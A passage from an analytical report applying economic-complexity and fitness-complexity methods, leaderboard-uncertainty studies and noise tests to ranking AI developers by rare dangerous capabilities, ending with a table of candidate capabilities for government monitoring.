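| A | 4 | 2.75 | 3.23 |
| B | 3 | 3.33 | 2.97 |
| C | 2 | 4.00 | 2.70 |
| D | 1 | 5.00 | 2.40 |
| E | 2 | 3.00 | 2.20 |

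In the first round, a developer's score is the average prevalence of its capabilities, so a low score is a sign of strength. E does well, with only A scoring lower. The second-round score is a kind of corrected breadth, so a high score is a sign of strength, and E comes last. D scores 2.40, the average breadth of the five developers that hold capability 1. E scores 2.20, the average of that 2.40 and E's own breadth of 2, which counts because E is the only holder of capability 5. Without capability 5, E would have tied with D.

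With more rounds, all the developers' scores approach the same value. *Measuring economic complexity of countries and products* (2015) notes that the differences can eventually become smaller than a computer can represent. The useful information is in the pattern of the remaining differences, which one can calculate directly. Two rounds of averaging are the same as multiplying the developers' scores by a matrix with the entries

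W(d,d′) = Σ_c M(d,c) · M(d′,c) / (k(d) · k(c))

Each entry W(d,d′) is the probability of landing on developer d′ after picking one of developer d's capabilities at random, then one of that capability's holders at random. Starting from D, the probability is 20% for every developer. Starting from E, it is 60% for E itself and 10% for each of the others.

An eigenvector of the matrix is a set of scores that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which the scores change. Giving every developer the same score is always an eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 1, but it says nothing about who is stronger. The economic complexity index is the eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue, which is about 0.55 here. Setting A's score to 1 gives:

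| A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −3.1 |

D's score is easy to check. The average of the five scores is about −0.33, which is 0.55 times −0.6.

E ranks far below D, although it holds everything that D holds and one capability more. The capability scores are just as odd. Each is the average score of the developers that hold the capability, which gives 1.0 for capability 4, 0.9 for capability 3, 0.7 for capability 2, −0.3 for capability 1 and −3.1 for capability 5. A monitor who read these scores as measures of difficulty would conclude that capability 5, which only E has, is easier than capability 1, which all five developers have.

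*Interpreting Economic Complexity* (Mealy, Farmer and Teytelboym, 2017) proves that the index is equivalent to a standard method for splitting a network into two groups, with many similarities inside each group and few between them. The index places developers along a line so that those with capabilities in common are close together, and rare shared capabilities count for more. E shares only capability 1, the most common one, with the others, so it ends up far from them. Its score of −3.1 means that E is unlike A, B and C, not that it is weak.

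They also stress that the index is "orthogonal" to breadth, meaning that multiplying each developer's score by its breadth and adding up the results gives zero. The two measures can still be correlated. In the invented table, their correlation is about 0.53 because developers with greater breadth mostly score higher.

Calling one end of the line strong is also a problem because reversing the sign of every score gives an equally good eigenvector, so someone has to choose the direction. Starting the averaging from breadth puts A at the top. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses the sign that makes product scores correlate negatively with prevalence. In the invented table, the capability scores have a weak positive correlation with prevalence, so that rule would reverse them and put E first and A last. Such a reversal is unlikely with thousands of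 products, but a list of dangerous capabilities might have only a dozen columns.

In trade, a low score for a rare product often makes sense. Chacua and Hartog (2026), in *Complexity*, give Harvard's ranking of 1,229 products for 2024, in which uranium and thorium ores come 1,225th. Few countries export these ores because few have the deposits, and an exporter doesn't need much other industry. A rare AI capability could similarly depend on one unusual dataset. But it could also be very hard and unrelated to what most developers work on, and the index would give it a low score either way. The Arc Institute, whose models have helped design working viruses that infect bacteria, would probably look like E in a table made up mostly of cyber capabilities.

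### Fitness and complexity

In 2012, Tacchella, Cristelli and colleagues, in *A New Metrics for Countries’ Fitness and Products’ Complexity*, proposed a different calculation. They observed that successful countries do not specialise in a few advanced products, but export nearly everything they can make, simple products included. Their method therefore adds up a country's products instead of averaging them. For developers and capabilities, the two updates are

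F̃_n(d) = Σ_c M(d,c) · Q_{n−1}(c)

Q̃_n(c) = 1 / Σ_d [M(d,c) / F_{n−1}(d)]

F is a developer's fitness and Q is a capability's complexity, or difficulty. Both updates use the scores from the previous round. After each round, one divides every fitness by the average fitness and every complexity by the average complexity:

F_n(d) = F̃_n(d) / mean(F̃_n)

Q_n(c) = Q̃_n(c) / mean(Q̃_n)

All scores start at 1. In the first round, each developer's fitness before scaling is therefore its breadth, and each capability's complexity is 1 divided by its prevalence. After scaling, A has a fitness of 1.67 and E has 0.83, while capabilities 4 and 5 both have a complexity of 1.65. The second round gives:

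| Developer | Fitness | Capability | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.03 | 1 | 0.21 |
| B | 1.03 | 2 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.53 | 3 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.20 | 4 | 2.22 |
| E | 1.20 | 5 | 1.11 |

E is now second, ahead of B, although B has three capabilities and E has two. Before scaling, E scores 1.98, with 1.65 for capability 5 and 0.33 for capability 1. B scores 1.70 because its three capabilities are more common. E can no longer rank below D, because an extra capability always increases the sum.

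Capabilities 4 and 5 are equally rare, but capability 4 scores twice as high. When a capability has only one holder, the second formula gives it its holder's fitness from the previous round. A's fitness in the first round was twice E's, because A had four capabilities and E had two.

Sbardella, Pugliese and colleagues (2018), in *The role of complex analysis in modeling economic growth*, illustrate the reasoning with nails and transistors. An industrialised country exports both, so we can learn little from its exports about which is harder to make. But countries with little industry also export nails, so nails must be easy to make. In the formula, each holder adds 1/F to the denominator, so a weak holder lowers the complexity a lot, while a strong holder makes little difference.

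Tacchella and his co-authors show the effect with four countries and made-up fitness values, including 4 for the United States, 3 for Austria and 0.5 for Mexico. If only Mexico exports a product, the average fitness of its exporters and the complexity from the paper's formula are both 0.5. If the United States and Austria export it too, the average rises to 2.5, which makes the product look five times as hard to make even though more countries can make it. The paper's formula instead gives a slightly lower complexity, 0.39.

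But a developer with few capabilities may not be weak. One that works only on biology would have a low breadth in a table with many cyber columns, and the formula would mark down its biological capability. The formula also uses only the developers that hold a capability, so it makes no difference which ones lack it. Yet if A, the strongest developer, had tried capability 5 and failed, that would be a good reason to think capability 5 is hard. Trade data contain little information of this kind, because a country that does not export a product may never have tried to make it, but a 0 in a carefully compiled capability table means that the developer's models failed a test.

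The method also tends to make any table look nested. *Ranking species in complex ecosystems through nestedness maximization* (2023) points out that the method's equations have the same form as a standard procedure for rescaling a table's rows and columns. Earlier work had found that sorting rows and columns by the resulting scores was an effective way to pack a table into nested form. Readers of a neatly sorted capability table should therefore check how many developers break the pattern, because the sorting can make specialists hard to notice.

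### The dispute over breadth

The two groups of researchers have argued for years about whether a ranking should reward breadth. In *Economic Complexity*, Pietronero, Cristelli and colleagues (2017), several of whom helped invent the fitness measure, imagine one country with ten products, whose complexities run from 1 to 10, and another with a single product of complexity 6. An index based on average complexity ranks the second country higher, at 6 against 5.5, although the first country also makes a product of complexity 6 and four more complex ones.

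They argue that this leads to absurd results. Their reconstruction of the index for 2015 ranked Qatar 31st and China 42nd, while fitness ranked China first and Qatar 118th. Pietronero, Gabrielli and Zaccaria (2019) added in *Economic Complexity* that if China closed every industry except its coalfish exports, it would rise from 40th to fourth on the index but fall from first to 169th by fitness.

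Some of these results depend on how researchers prepare the data, though the objection to averaging does not. In 2019 the inventors of the index were running two separate websites, at Harvard and MIT. For 2016, Saudi Arabia ranked 29th and China 33rd on MIT's site, but 50th and 18th on Harvard's. Pietronero and his co-authors also complained that the index makes oil look complex because rich countries such as the United States and Norway export it, but crude oil is fourth from the bottom in Harvard's ranking for 2024.

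Tacchella and colleagues' fitness ranking also gave a surprising result, with Italy above the United States because Italy had a comparative advantage in more products of about the same average complexity.

Statistical tests have not settled the matter. In 2017, Hidalgo's group introduced a measure called ECI+ and reported that it predicted economic growth better than either the old index or fitness. Pietronero and colleagues replied that ECI+ was mathematically identical to fitness, and they say Hidalgo's group then accepted this. If the two measures are identical, they should have predicted growth equally well, so the most likely explanation is that someone calculated one of them incorrectly. Pietronero and colleagues also say that the fitness rankings from Hidalgo's group did not match the published ones.

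The best case for leaving breadth out comes from Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Theory of Economic Complexity*. In their simplest model, an economy has one hidden ingredient with probability r, and an activity needs it with probability q. Output is then proportional to

Y = 1 − q(1 − r)

which is 1 minus the chance that the activity needs an ingredient the economy lacks. Hidalgo and Stojkoski turn output into a table of 1s and 0s with the usual rule for trade data, which gives 1s for relative specialisation. This produces two blocks. Economies with above-average r get 1s only in demanding activities, and those with below-average r get them only in undemanding ones.

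In one example with five economies and six activities, the two strongest economies specialise in the three demanding activities and the two weakest in the other three. The middle economy gets a 1 for all six. Ranking by breadth would put the middle economy first, but the index gives the two strongest economies a score of 1, the middle one 0 and the two weakest −1. In a larger simulation with ten ingredients, 100 economies and 1,000 activities, the index ranked the economies perfectly by r, while breadth peaked at an r of about 0.8. Hidalgo and Stojkoski think this is why small, advanced and somewhat specialised economies such as Singapore and Switzerland do well on the index.

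A separate model supports the link to hidden ingredients. *Across Time and (Product) Space* (2025) infers which ingredients each country has and finds that the index has a correlation above 0.5 with the number and average complexity of those ingredients.

However, the argument against breadth depends on that rule. Japan can make plenty of simple goods and still get a 0 for them because they are a small part of its exports. A capability table uses a fixed cutoff instead, so a developer doesn't lose its 1 for an easy capability by getting better at a hard one. With a fixed cutoff, Hidalgo and Stojkoski's formula gives a nested table. If the cutoff is an output of 0.6, an economy needs an r of at least 0.2 for an activity with q = 0.5 and at least 0.5 for one with q = 0.8. Every economy that reaches the cutoff in the harder activity therefore reaches it in the easier one too, and breadth never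 ranks a weaker economy above a stronger one.

Hidalgo and Stojkoski also tested the index on economies that are good at different things. They set each economy's chance of having each ingredient by mixing its general level with random numbers. The index tracked the average well when the general level's weight was above about 0.4, but stopped working at around 0.35. If dangerous capabilities mostly rise with general ability, the index might rank developers correctly, but a general ability score such as the Epoch index would already do that. A network ranking would be most useful where developers specialise, but that is also where it is least reliable.

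For dangerous capabilities, the fitness researchers have the better argument about developers. A developer that gains the ability to attack networks is no less able to help with a biological weapon, so an extra 1 should never lower its score. Their case for the difficulty formula is weaker, because the formula assumes that a developer with few capabilities can have only easy ones.

### What complexity weights added in a study of AI exports

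Moon and colleagues applied these ideas to the hardware behind AI. They studied countries' exports, from 2007 to 2023, of the 103 kinds of equipment, components and materials on the World Trade Organization's list of AI-enabling goods. They used the eigenvector method to calculate each good's complexity from trade in about 5,000 products, then rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. A country's score is the sum of the complexities of the AI-enabling goods in which it specialises. The score therefore measures difficulty as the index does and counts breadth as the fitness researchers do.

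| Economy | AI-enabling goods, 2023 | Average complexity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 64 | 0.691 | 44.2 |
| China | 66 | 0.623 | 41.1 |
| Germany | 61 | 0.654 | 39.9 |
| United States | 53 | 0.656 | 34.8 |
| Taiwan | 52 | 0.666 | 34.6 |

Japan comes ahead of China despite specialising in two fewer goods, because its goods are more complex on average. Otherwise the top five are in the same order as in a plain count. Across all 162 economies, the weighted score has a correlation of 0.997 with the number of goods, because the number of goods varies more than their average complexity. Among the economies in the table, the number of goods differs by about a quarter and average complexity by about a tenth, and the counts fall much lower farther down the ranking. Moon and colleagues conclude that the number of goods largely determines the score and that the weights mainly affect particular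 rankings.

Complexity weights might matter more for dangerous capabilities, since taking over a hardened network is much harder than solving a beginner's hacking puzzle. But the weights would then have to be right, and the two methods already give different results for capability 5.

The study also included a method for estimating which goods a country might move into next. Two goods are close if many countries specialise in both. In a capability table, the closeness of two capabilities would be the number of developers that hold both, divided by the number that hold the more common one. A developer's relatedness to a capability it lacks would be that capability's total closeness to the capabilities the developer has, divided by its total closeness to all other capabilities.

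For capability 4 in the invented table, B's relatedness is 100%, C's is 52%, and D's and E's are 19%, so B is the natural candidate to acquire it next. The measure is useless for capability 5 because A, B, C and D all get 100%. The only capability close to capability 5 is capability 1, which everyone has.

Moon and colleagues measured each country's potential by multiplying relatedness by complexity and averaging the result over the goods the country still lacked. They then compared potential in 2007–2011 with changes in exports by 2019–2023. Among 141 economies, those with more potential saw a larger rise in the share of AI-enabling goods in their exports. The link between potential and the number of goods in which they specialised was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). A developer gaining a new capability is more like a country specialising in a new good than one increasing its export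 share, so the study gives little support for using relatedness to predict which developer will gain a capability next.

A monitor cannot tell from the export scores themselves which countries' developers hold a dangerous capability. The scores leave out software, model performance and access to computing power, and many of the listed goods also have uses outside AI. The United States ranks fourth, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there.

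### AI models and test questions

No published study seems to have applied either method to AI developers and dangerous capabilities. The closest work ranks individual models on ordinary benchmarks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, jointly scored 30 language models and 35,550 questions from six benchmarks of mathematics, science, reasoning and general knowledge. A model's score rises more when it answers a hard question correctly, and a question counts as harder when capable models get it wrong.

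The resulting ranking was similar to one by plain accuracy, with most differences between models that were close together. In one larger change, Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model that answered 20.2% of questions correctly, ranked above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, which answered 30.5%, because it got 5.5% of the hard questions right and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite got only 2.4%. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. The difficulty scores look more convincing because they matched the consensus of human judges 90% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple ranking and 50% to 53% for three versions of item response theory, the approach behind the Epoch index.

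The method would treat capability 5 very differently, because it calculates difficulty from failures. It divides each developer's competence score equally among the capabilities that developer lacks, and a capability's difficulty is the total it receives. If all five developers start with a score of 1, A's whole point goes to capability 5, the only one it lacks. Capability 5 also receives half a point from B, a third from C and a quarter from D, for a total of 2.08. Capability 4 receives 1.42. Zhang and colleagues leave out questions that every model answers correctly, so capability 1 has no score. They also add a small equal amount to every score in each round, which would not change the order here.

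| Capability | Prevalence | Economic complexity index | Fitness and complexity, second round | Zhang and colleagues' method, first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −0.3 | 0.21 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.22 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 1 | −3.1 | 1.11 | 2.08 |

The scales differ, so only the order within each column is meaningful. All three methods rank capabilities 2, 3 and 4 as increasingly hard, as does prevalence alone. Capability 5 is the easiest by the index, second-hardest by fitness and complexity, and hardest by Zhang and colleagues' method. The last result makes the most sense if A really tried and failed. If nobody has tested A, its cell should be blank. Without A's point, capability 5 drops to 1.08, below capability 4.

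Difficulty scores therefore need checking against something outside the table. *Economic complexity at subnational level* (2026) compared products' complexity scores with an established measure based on the incomes of the places that export them. Only the scores from international trade data correlated with that measure, which is a bad sign for using these methods on other kinds of table. Chacua and Hartog, who are sympathetic to the index, also warn that its default assumptions may not suit new fields. For dangerous capabilities, difficulty scores could be compared with the time human experts need for the same task, such as AISI's estimate of 20 hours for The Last Ones. If a method rates a 20-hour attack as easier than a one-hour puzzle, readers should have little confidence in how it ranks capabilities that nobody has timed.

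## How stable the rankings are

A monitor that picks companies to watch from a count or a ranking needs to know whether a few more test runs, a different cutoff or one extra developer would have changed its picks. It can find out by making such changes, recalculating and comparing the results.

### Moving the cutoff

In May 2026, Anthropic's newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three. Both companies count as holders if the cutoff is one success in ten attempts, but only Anthropic does if the cutoff is half. Kimi K3's single success that summer makes Moonshot a third holder only at the one-in-ten cutoff.

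Chance variation between runs can also affect the rankings. Suppose the three models' true success rates equal the observed rates of 60%, 30% and 10%, and testers give each model ten new attempts.

| Minimum successes in ten | Holders in the actual results | Chance that a retest finds the same number | Chance that a retest finds at most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 2 | 2 | 66% | 78% |
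| 5 | 1 | 73% | over 99% |

A retest would find three holders nearly two times in three with a cutoff of one, but almost never with a cutoff of five. More attempts would reduce the effect of luck, but someone would still have to choose the cutoff. One reason to prefer the lowest cutoff is that an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

Economists also have to choose a cutoff when they measure relative specialisation, and they usually use 1. *The Software Complexity of Nations* (2024) applies this rule to countries and programming languages, then tries other cutoffs. The resulting economic complexity scores have a correlation with the standard ones of 0.979 when the cutoff is 0.75, and 0.903 when it is 1.25. However, in one of the study's regressions, the index is statistically significant at cutoffs of 0.75 and 1 but not at 1.25. In trade data, Mealy and colleagues found that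 lowering the cutoff brings the index closer to plain breadth, until the two correlate perfectly at zero.

Fitness scores are more sensitive to the cutoff. *On Economic Complexity and the Fitness of Nations* (Morrison, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2017) recalculated them from 2010 trade data at higher cutoffs. Many countries' scores drifted towards zero at a cutoff of 3, and all but one country's did at 6 and above. The biggest winners at cutoffs of 5, 6 and 7 were Antigua, Finland and "North and Central America", which is a label for some unclassified exports rather than a country.

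Raising the cutoff leaves the table mostly empty. Tests that only one or two developers can pass do the same, so a table of the most dangerous capabilities may well resemble trade data with a cutoff of 6 more than trade data with a cutoff of 1.

### Changing the columns and rows

Dropping capability 1 from the invented table would leave D's row empty, so D couldn't be scored. E would have only capability 5, which no other developer has. Only A, B and C would still be connected, through capabilities 2 and 3. A compiler might reasonably drop capability 1 because all five developers have it, so it can't help tell them apart.

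With the least informative column removed, the economic complexity index no longer ranks A, B and C sensibly. It gives all three the same score, although A has three of the remaining capabilities and C has one. The index is based on the best way to split the network in two, and the network is now in two disconnected pieces. The second-largest eigenvalue is therefore 1, and its eigenvector only records which piece each developer belongs to.

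Narrow columns cause a different problem. Morrison and colleagues also applied the fitness method to patents, sorted into several thousand fine classes. Among the 14 countries with the most patents, only the United States, Japan and Germany had a fitness much above zero, and after about 2008 only Japan did. In the 2005 results, "Manure or urine pouches" was among the most complex classes because only one country specialised in it. The main pharmaceutical classes, in each of which more than ten countries specialised, had complexities of practically zero. Using coarser classes removed much of the instability. Splitting "cyberattack" into dozens of narrow skills, many held by a single developer, would probably give results like those from the fine patent classes.

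Missing rows can also change the rankings. *Measuring economic complexity of countries and products* compares a full set of 132 countries with a smaller set of 72 that had better data. In the smaller set, soy beans ranked near the top for complexity because the only exporters above the cutoff were the United States, Brazil and Argentina. The full set adds five more exporters, including Malawi and Zambia, and the score drops.

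The same thing happens in the invented table if a compiler discovers a sixth developer whose only capability is number 4. After two rounds of the fitness calculation, the new row moves capability 4 from the hardest of the five to the second-easiest. It now ranks as easier than capability 2, which three developers have, although the number of developers with capability 4 has only risen from one to two. Small specialised laboratories are the developers a compiler is most likely to overlook, and their rows change difficulty scores the most.

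### When to stop the fitness calculation

The fitness method repeats its two updates until someone decides to stop. In the invented table, the specialist E ranks above or below B depending on when they stop.

| Round | B's fitness | E's fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The order keeps flipping because each update uses scores from the previous round. Fitness in round 4 depends on complexity in round 3, which depends on fitness in round 2, so the even and odd rounds form two separate series. E leads the even series until round 26. B leads both series from round 27 onwards, though this isn't apparent from the first ten rounds.

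The scores themselves never settle at useful values. A's fitness approaches 5, the most it can be when the average is 1, while everyone else's shrinks towards zero. In *On the convergence of the Fitness-Complexity Algorithm*, Pugliese, Zaccaria and Pietronero (2014) worked out when scores fall to zero. Sorting the table by the final scores gathers the 1s on one side. Some scores fall to zero if a diagonal line from the weakest actor and easiest activity to the strongest actor and hardest activity passes through the empty corner. They proved this for simple tables and checked it numerically for others. In trade data for 1995 to 2010, nearly all countries kept a positive score. In many years of an older dataset, more than half the countries fell to zero, and in some years of patent data only one country kept a positive score.

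Scores that shrink towards zero can still give a stable ranking, because they can shrink at different speeds and stay in order. In one of Pugliese and colleagues' five-by-five examples, deleting a single 1 sends every score but one to zero without changing the ranking. But scores that fall at nearly the same speed can take many rounds to change places. In trade data for 1990, the last swap came in round 1,892.

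Their remedy is a stopping rule that estimates how fast each actor's score is falling, calculates the round in which each pair of neighbours in the ranking would swap places, and stops the calculation once the nearest swap is too far off to wait for. After round 1,892, the next predicted swap was at about round 3.7 million. *Technological Fitness and Regional Growth in Japan* (2026) still uses this rule, with a limit of 100,000 rounds.

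The rule works less well on the invented table. In round 10, when E leads the even series, it predicts that B will overtake E around round 84, but B does so in round 28. The rule assumes that the scores are already falling at steady rates, and in round 10 they aren't. The table is so small that running thousands of rounds and looking at both series takes almost no time.

Servedio, Buttà and colleagues (2018), in *A new and stable estimation method of country economic fitness*, instead changed the equations so that no score can reach zero. In the notation for developers and capabilities, their version is

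F(d) = δ + Σ_c M(d,c) / P(c)

P(c) = δ + Σ_d M(d,c) / F(d)

P measures how easy a capability is, and δ is a small positive constant. The scores now settle quickly. Servedio and colleagues then rescale them and let δ go to zero, so nobody has to choose its value. On 2007 trade data, the new country scores followed the old ones closely, with a correlation of 0.989 around a fitted curve.

That last step works for trade because there are far more products than countries, over 4,000 against 161. With δ at zero, the values of 1/P in the rescaled equations must add up to the number of capabilities minus the number of developers. The invented table has five of each, so the sum would have to be zero, which is impossible because every P is positive. A capability table could easily have more developers than capabilities, and whoever compiles it would have to keep δ above zero and test several values.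 The choice happens to make little difference in the invented table. With δ at 1, B gets about 2.26 and E about 1.93, and B is still ahead with δ at 0.1.

Scores in small tables can also collapse suddenly, as Morrison and colleagues describe. In their example, several countries export the same products and so have equal fitness. Then one country gains a product that only it exports, and the others all gain the same other product. If these other countries outnumber the original products, their fitness falls to exactly zero. This particular case doesn't affect world trade, but it could affect a table with 15 developers and ten capabilities. A developer that was first to some new capability could reduce every other developer's score to zero, even though none of them had lost a capability.

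### Wrong cells

Export data contain mistakes, so economists have tested their rankings by adding more errors to the data. In *How metrics for economic complexity are affected by noise* (2014), Battiston, Cristelli and colleagues were surprised to find that the nonlinear fitness method was much more stable than simpler linear ones when the data had significant noise. *Measuring economic complexity of countries and products* cites their estimate that about 7% of the cells in trade data are wrong. It randomly reverses 1%, 5% and 10% of the cells in a table of 132 countries and 723 products, and compares the rankings before and after. The ranking of countries was most stable with the standard fitness formula or one close to it. Versions that gave more weight to a product's weakest exporter made the ranking of products less stable.

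Servedio and colleagues also raised the chance of reversing each cell from zero to one. The country ranking broke down only when they reversed about half the cells, which leaves no information about the original table. The old and new equations did equally well.

These results seem to contradict Morrison and colleagues, who call the fitness method inherently unstable and prefer the linear one. The findings probably differ because the changes tested were different. Random reversals are spread over the whole table, and a country with 723 cells can have 50 wrong ones without its score changing much. Morrison and colleagues looked at changes to products with a single exporter, where the result depends on one cell. They also note that earlier work found the ranking of countries robust to noise and the complexity of products much less so. A monitor that wants to know which capabilities are rare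 or hard would rely on the equivalent of product complexity, the less robust measure.

A table of developers has far fewer cells, so errors average out less. With 15 developers and 12 capabilities, a 7% error rate means each developer has a 58% chance of having at least one wrong cell, and each capability has a 66% chance. If a developer has a breadth of four, one wrong cell changes it by a quarter.

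Random reversals also tend to inflate the number of developers shown as holding a rare capability. If only one of the 15 developers has a capability, 14 zeros could wrongly become 1s but only one 1 could become a zero, so the table would show 1.9 holders on average. Real capability tables probably undercount holders instead, because testers miss abilities through weak elicitation more often than they credit a model with an ability it lacks. A noise test should therefore use separate error rates for 1s and 0s rather than the single rate from the trade studies.

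In simulations by Hidalgo and Stojkoski, the economic complexity index tolerated a good deal of randomness in which ingredients an economy has. This is a different test, because the table recording the economy's output is correct in those simulations.

### How easily AI leaderboards change order

Leaderboards have much more data than any table of dangerous capabilities, but their top places are still unsettled. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, where 173 models had attempted 500 programming tasks and two models tied for first at 79.2%. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all the models again, 5,000 times. The two leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place model in 26.4%.

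Each draw keeps all the models' results on a task together, since an easy task raises every model's score. Each draw also has fewer tasks than the full set, because ordinary resampling is unreliable when models are nearly tied. Small gaps in the observed scores may be due to luck, and using fewer tasks adds enough noise to outweigh them.

Xu and colleagues also estimate that the leaders' score is 0.9 percentage points too high, because the top score usually reflects some luck as well as skill. In 2025 the record on this benchmark rose 13 times, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. To test their correction for luck, they ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score across the benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73. The same correction would matter for a developer whose best model barely passes a cutoff.

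On leaderboards based on votes, a tiny share of the votes can decide first place. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the votes whose removal would most change the ranking on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LM Arena). Removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, was enough to replace the top model. Their method finds the worst case, and removing two votes at random would rarely have this effect. The method also identifies the most influential votes so that people can inspect them. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written questions, were considerably harder to change.

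A ranking can depend as much on the test set-up as on the data. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) compares models under 26 configurations of the software that runs the test. In 11 pairs of models, one scored higher overall, but on the questions where neither model's result changed with the configuration, seven of the pairs were tied and the other four differed on just one question. Their ranking therefore depended mostly or entirely on questions where the set-up could change the result. Those might simply be the hard questions, which ought to separate models, but the choice of set-up still determines which model scores higher on them.

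*One prompt is not enough* (2026) finds something similar for embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. When one model gets its best prompt and its rivals get their worst, any of the six models tested can rank first or close to it. For the larger models, most of this effect came from the rivals' bad prompts, because the larger models' ranks moved far less when they got their best prompt and the rivals kept their reported scores. Readers of a comparison should therefore check how well the tester ran the competing models.

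Xu and colleagues and *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) both recommend giving each model a range of possible ranks. The latter builds the range from statistical tests on pairs of models. Xu and colleagues build it from their random draws, then group models whose ranges overlap at some rank. On SWE-bench Verified, their method puts 13 models in the leading group. It is quite uncertain which of the 13 is best, but there is stronger evidence that none of the other 160 is.

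### Comparing the table with random ones

A table can contain meaningless patterns even if every cell is correct. To check for this, researchers compare the table with random ones that have the same row and column totals, which they make by randomly swapping entries in the real table. For example, if developer A has capability 4 but not 5, and developer E has 5 but not 4, they can trade without changing any developer's breadth or any capability's prevalence. After many such swaps, only the totals remain from the original. Researchers can then count how often a random table shows the pattern as strongly as the real one.

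The invented table is too small to give a convincing answer. All five developers have capability 1, and D has no other capability, so the cells for capability 1 and for D can't change. Only 13 tables, including the original, have the same totals. If all 13 are equally likely, the smallest possible probability for any pattern is 1 in 13, or 7.7%, which is above the 5% threshold researchers usually use. In four of the 13, a developer with just two capabilities is the only holder of one of them, so E's position as a specialist could easily be due to chance.

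Comparing the real table with random ones is more useful when the table is larger, because a larger table can be arranged in many more ways. Only tested cells should be swapped, since moving the blanks would produce random tables that show developers holding capabilities they were never tested for. A pattern may also look unusual against one kind of random table and ordinary against another, and Mariani and colleagues distinguish nine basic ways of randomising a network.

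A related comparison shows whether a complexity score is worth calculating. *The Build-Up of Diversity in Complex Ecosystems* (Tacchella, Di Clemente and colleagues, 2016) uses a random table with 1s scattered over one triangle and none in the other, roughly the nested shape of real trade data. In that table, the number of exporters a product had almost determined its complexity rank. In trade data for 2010, the score captured information that a plain count would miss, because some products with few exporters ranked low when one of those exporters made little else. If a capability table behaved like the random one, its compiler could rank capabilities by number of holders instead.

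### Testing the short list

For deciding what to monitor, the exact order of capabilities matters less than which of them have at most two holders. A compiler can test that short list as follows:

1. For each tested cell, draw a true success rate that fits the test results, simulate the same number of attempts, and apply the cutoff.
2. Fill each blank with a 1 or a 0 at random, using the estimated probability that the developer has the capability.
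3. Count the holders of each capability, repeat the whole exercise several thousand times, and record how often each capability has at most two.
4. Do this again with other reasonable cutoffs, and with each test left out in turn.
5. Leave out one developer at a time and recalculate any network scores. For the counts, add one unknown holder instead.

The first step should allow for the true success rate differing from the observed one. Otherwise, a model that failed ten times would fail in every simulation. If all success rates were equally likely before the test, a model that failed ten times would still have a 48% chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts. That assumption overrates weak models, and results from easier tests can give a better one. When several cells depend on the same unknown, such as a new test's difficulty, the compiler should draw that unknown first and use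 it for all of them.

The results for different cutoffs belong in separate columns, because an average would hide how much they depend on the cutoff. For example, one column could show that there are at most two holders in 37% of simulations if one success counts, and another that this rises to over 99% if five are needed.

The last step treats counts differently because removing a developer can only make a capability look rarer, and the main error to worry about is a holder that nobody has found. In the invented table, capability 3 has two holders and would drop off the list if a third were found. Capabilities 4 and 5 would stay on the list even if one more holder of each were found.

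The table below shows why the short list can be more stable than exact counts. It assumes 15 developers and an independent 7% chance of error in every cell.

| True number of holders | Chance that the table shows the right number | Chance that it shows at most two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 76% |
| 2 | 39% | 44% |
| 3 | 41% | 9% |
| 5 | 44% | 0.2% |

A capability with one true holder stays on the list about three times in four, although its count is correct only slightly more than a third of the time. A capability with five true holders is almost never listed by mistake. Many errors don't affect which capabilities are listed, because listing depends only on whether the count is above two. A capability's exact rank also depends on errors in all the other columns, and when several capabilities have one holder each, a single wrong cell can reorder them.

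The list is least reliable for capabilities with exactly two holders, because a single false 1 removes them. If the only errors are missed abilities, capabilities with one or two holders always stay on the list, but a capability with three is added by mistake about 20% of the time. A monitor that trusted the table would then watch too few companies.

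## Using the results to decide whom to monitor

A monitor can start with a short list of rare capabilities, but not everything on it will be worth watching. A good target meets four conditions: misuse could do severe harm, few developers hold the capability, the monitor can identify those developers and reach them by law or agreement, and enough time remains before others acquire it. Here is how four capabilities stood on the last three conditions in early December 2026.

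| Capability | Known holders | Can a monitor control access through them? | Time before anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over a small, poorly defended network (The Last Ones) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot | No, because Moonshot has published weights | None |
| Breaking into a hardened network (Zero Energy) | OpenAI (Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed, and AISI had not yet tested Anthropic's or Google's newest models) | Yes, if the monitor is the US government | Probably until some time in 2027 |
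| Finding new weaknesses in deployed cryptography | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes, if the monitor is the US government | Unknown |
| Designing working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria | Arc Institute and Stanford researchers | No, because Arc has published weights | None, if Evo 2 can do it |

The hardened network and the cryptography are better targets for monitoring. Designing viral genomes is also a rare capability, but monitoring Arc would achieve little because others can run its models. A capability may also be rare because no other developer wanted it, and a monitor can ignore such a capability if its misuse would hurt no one.

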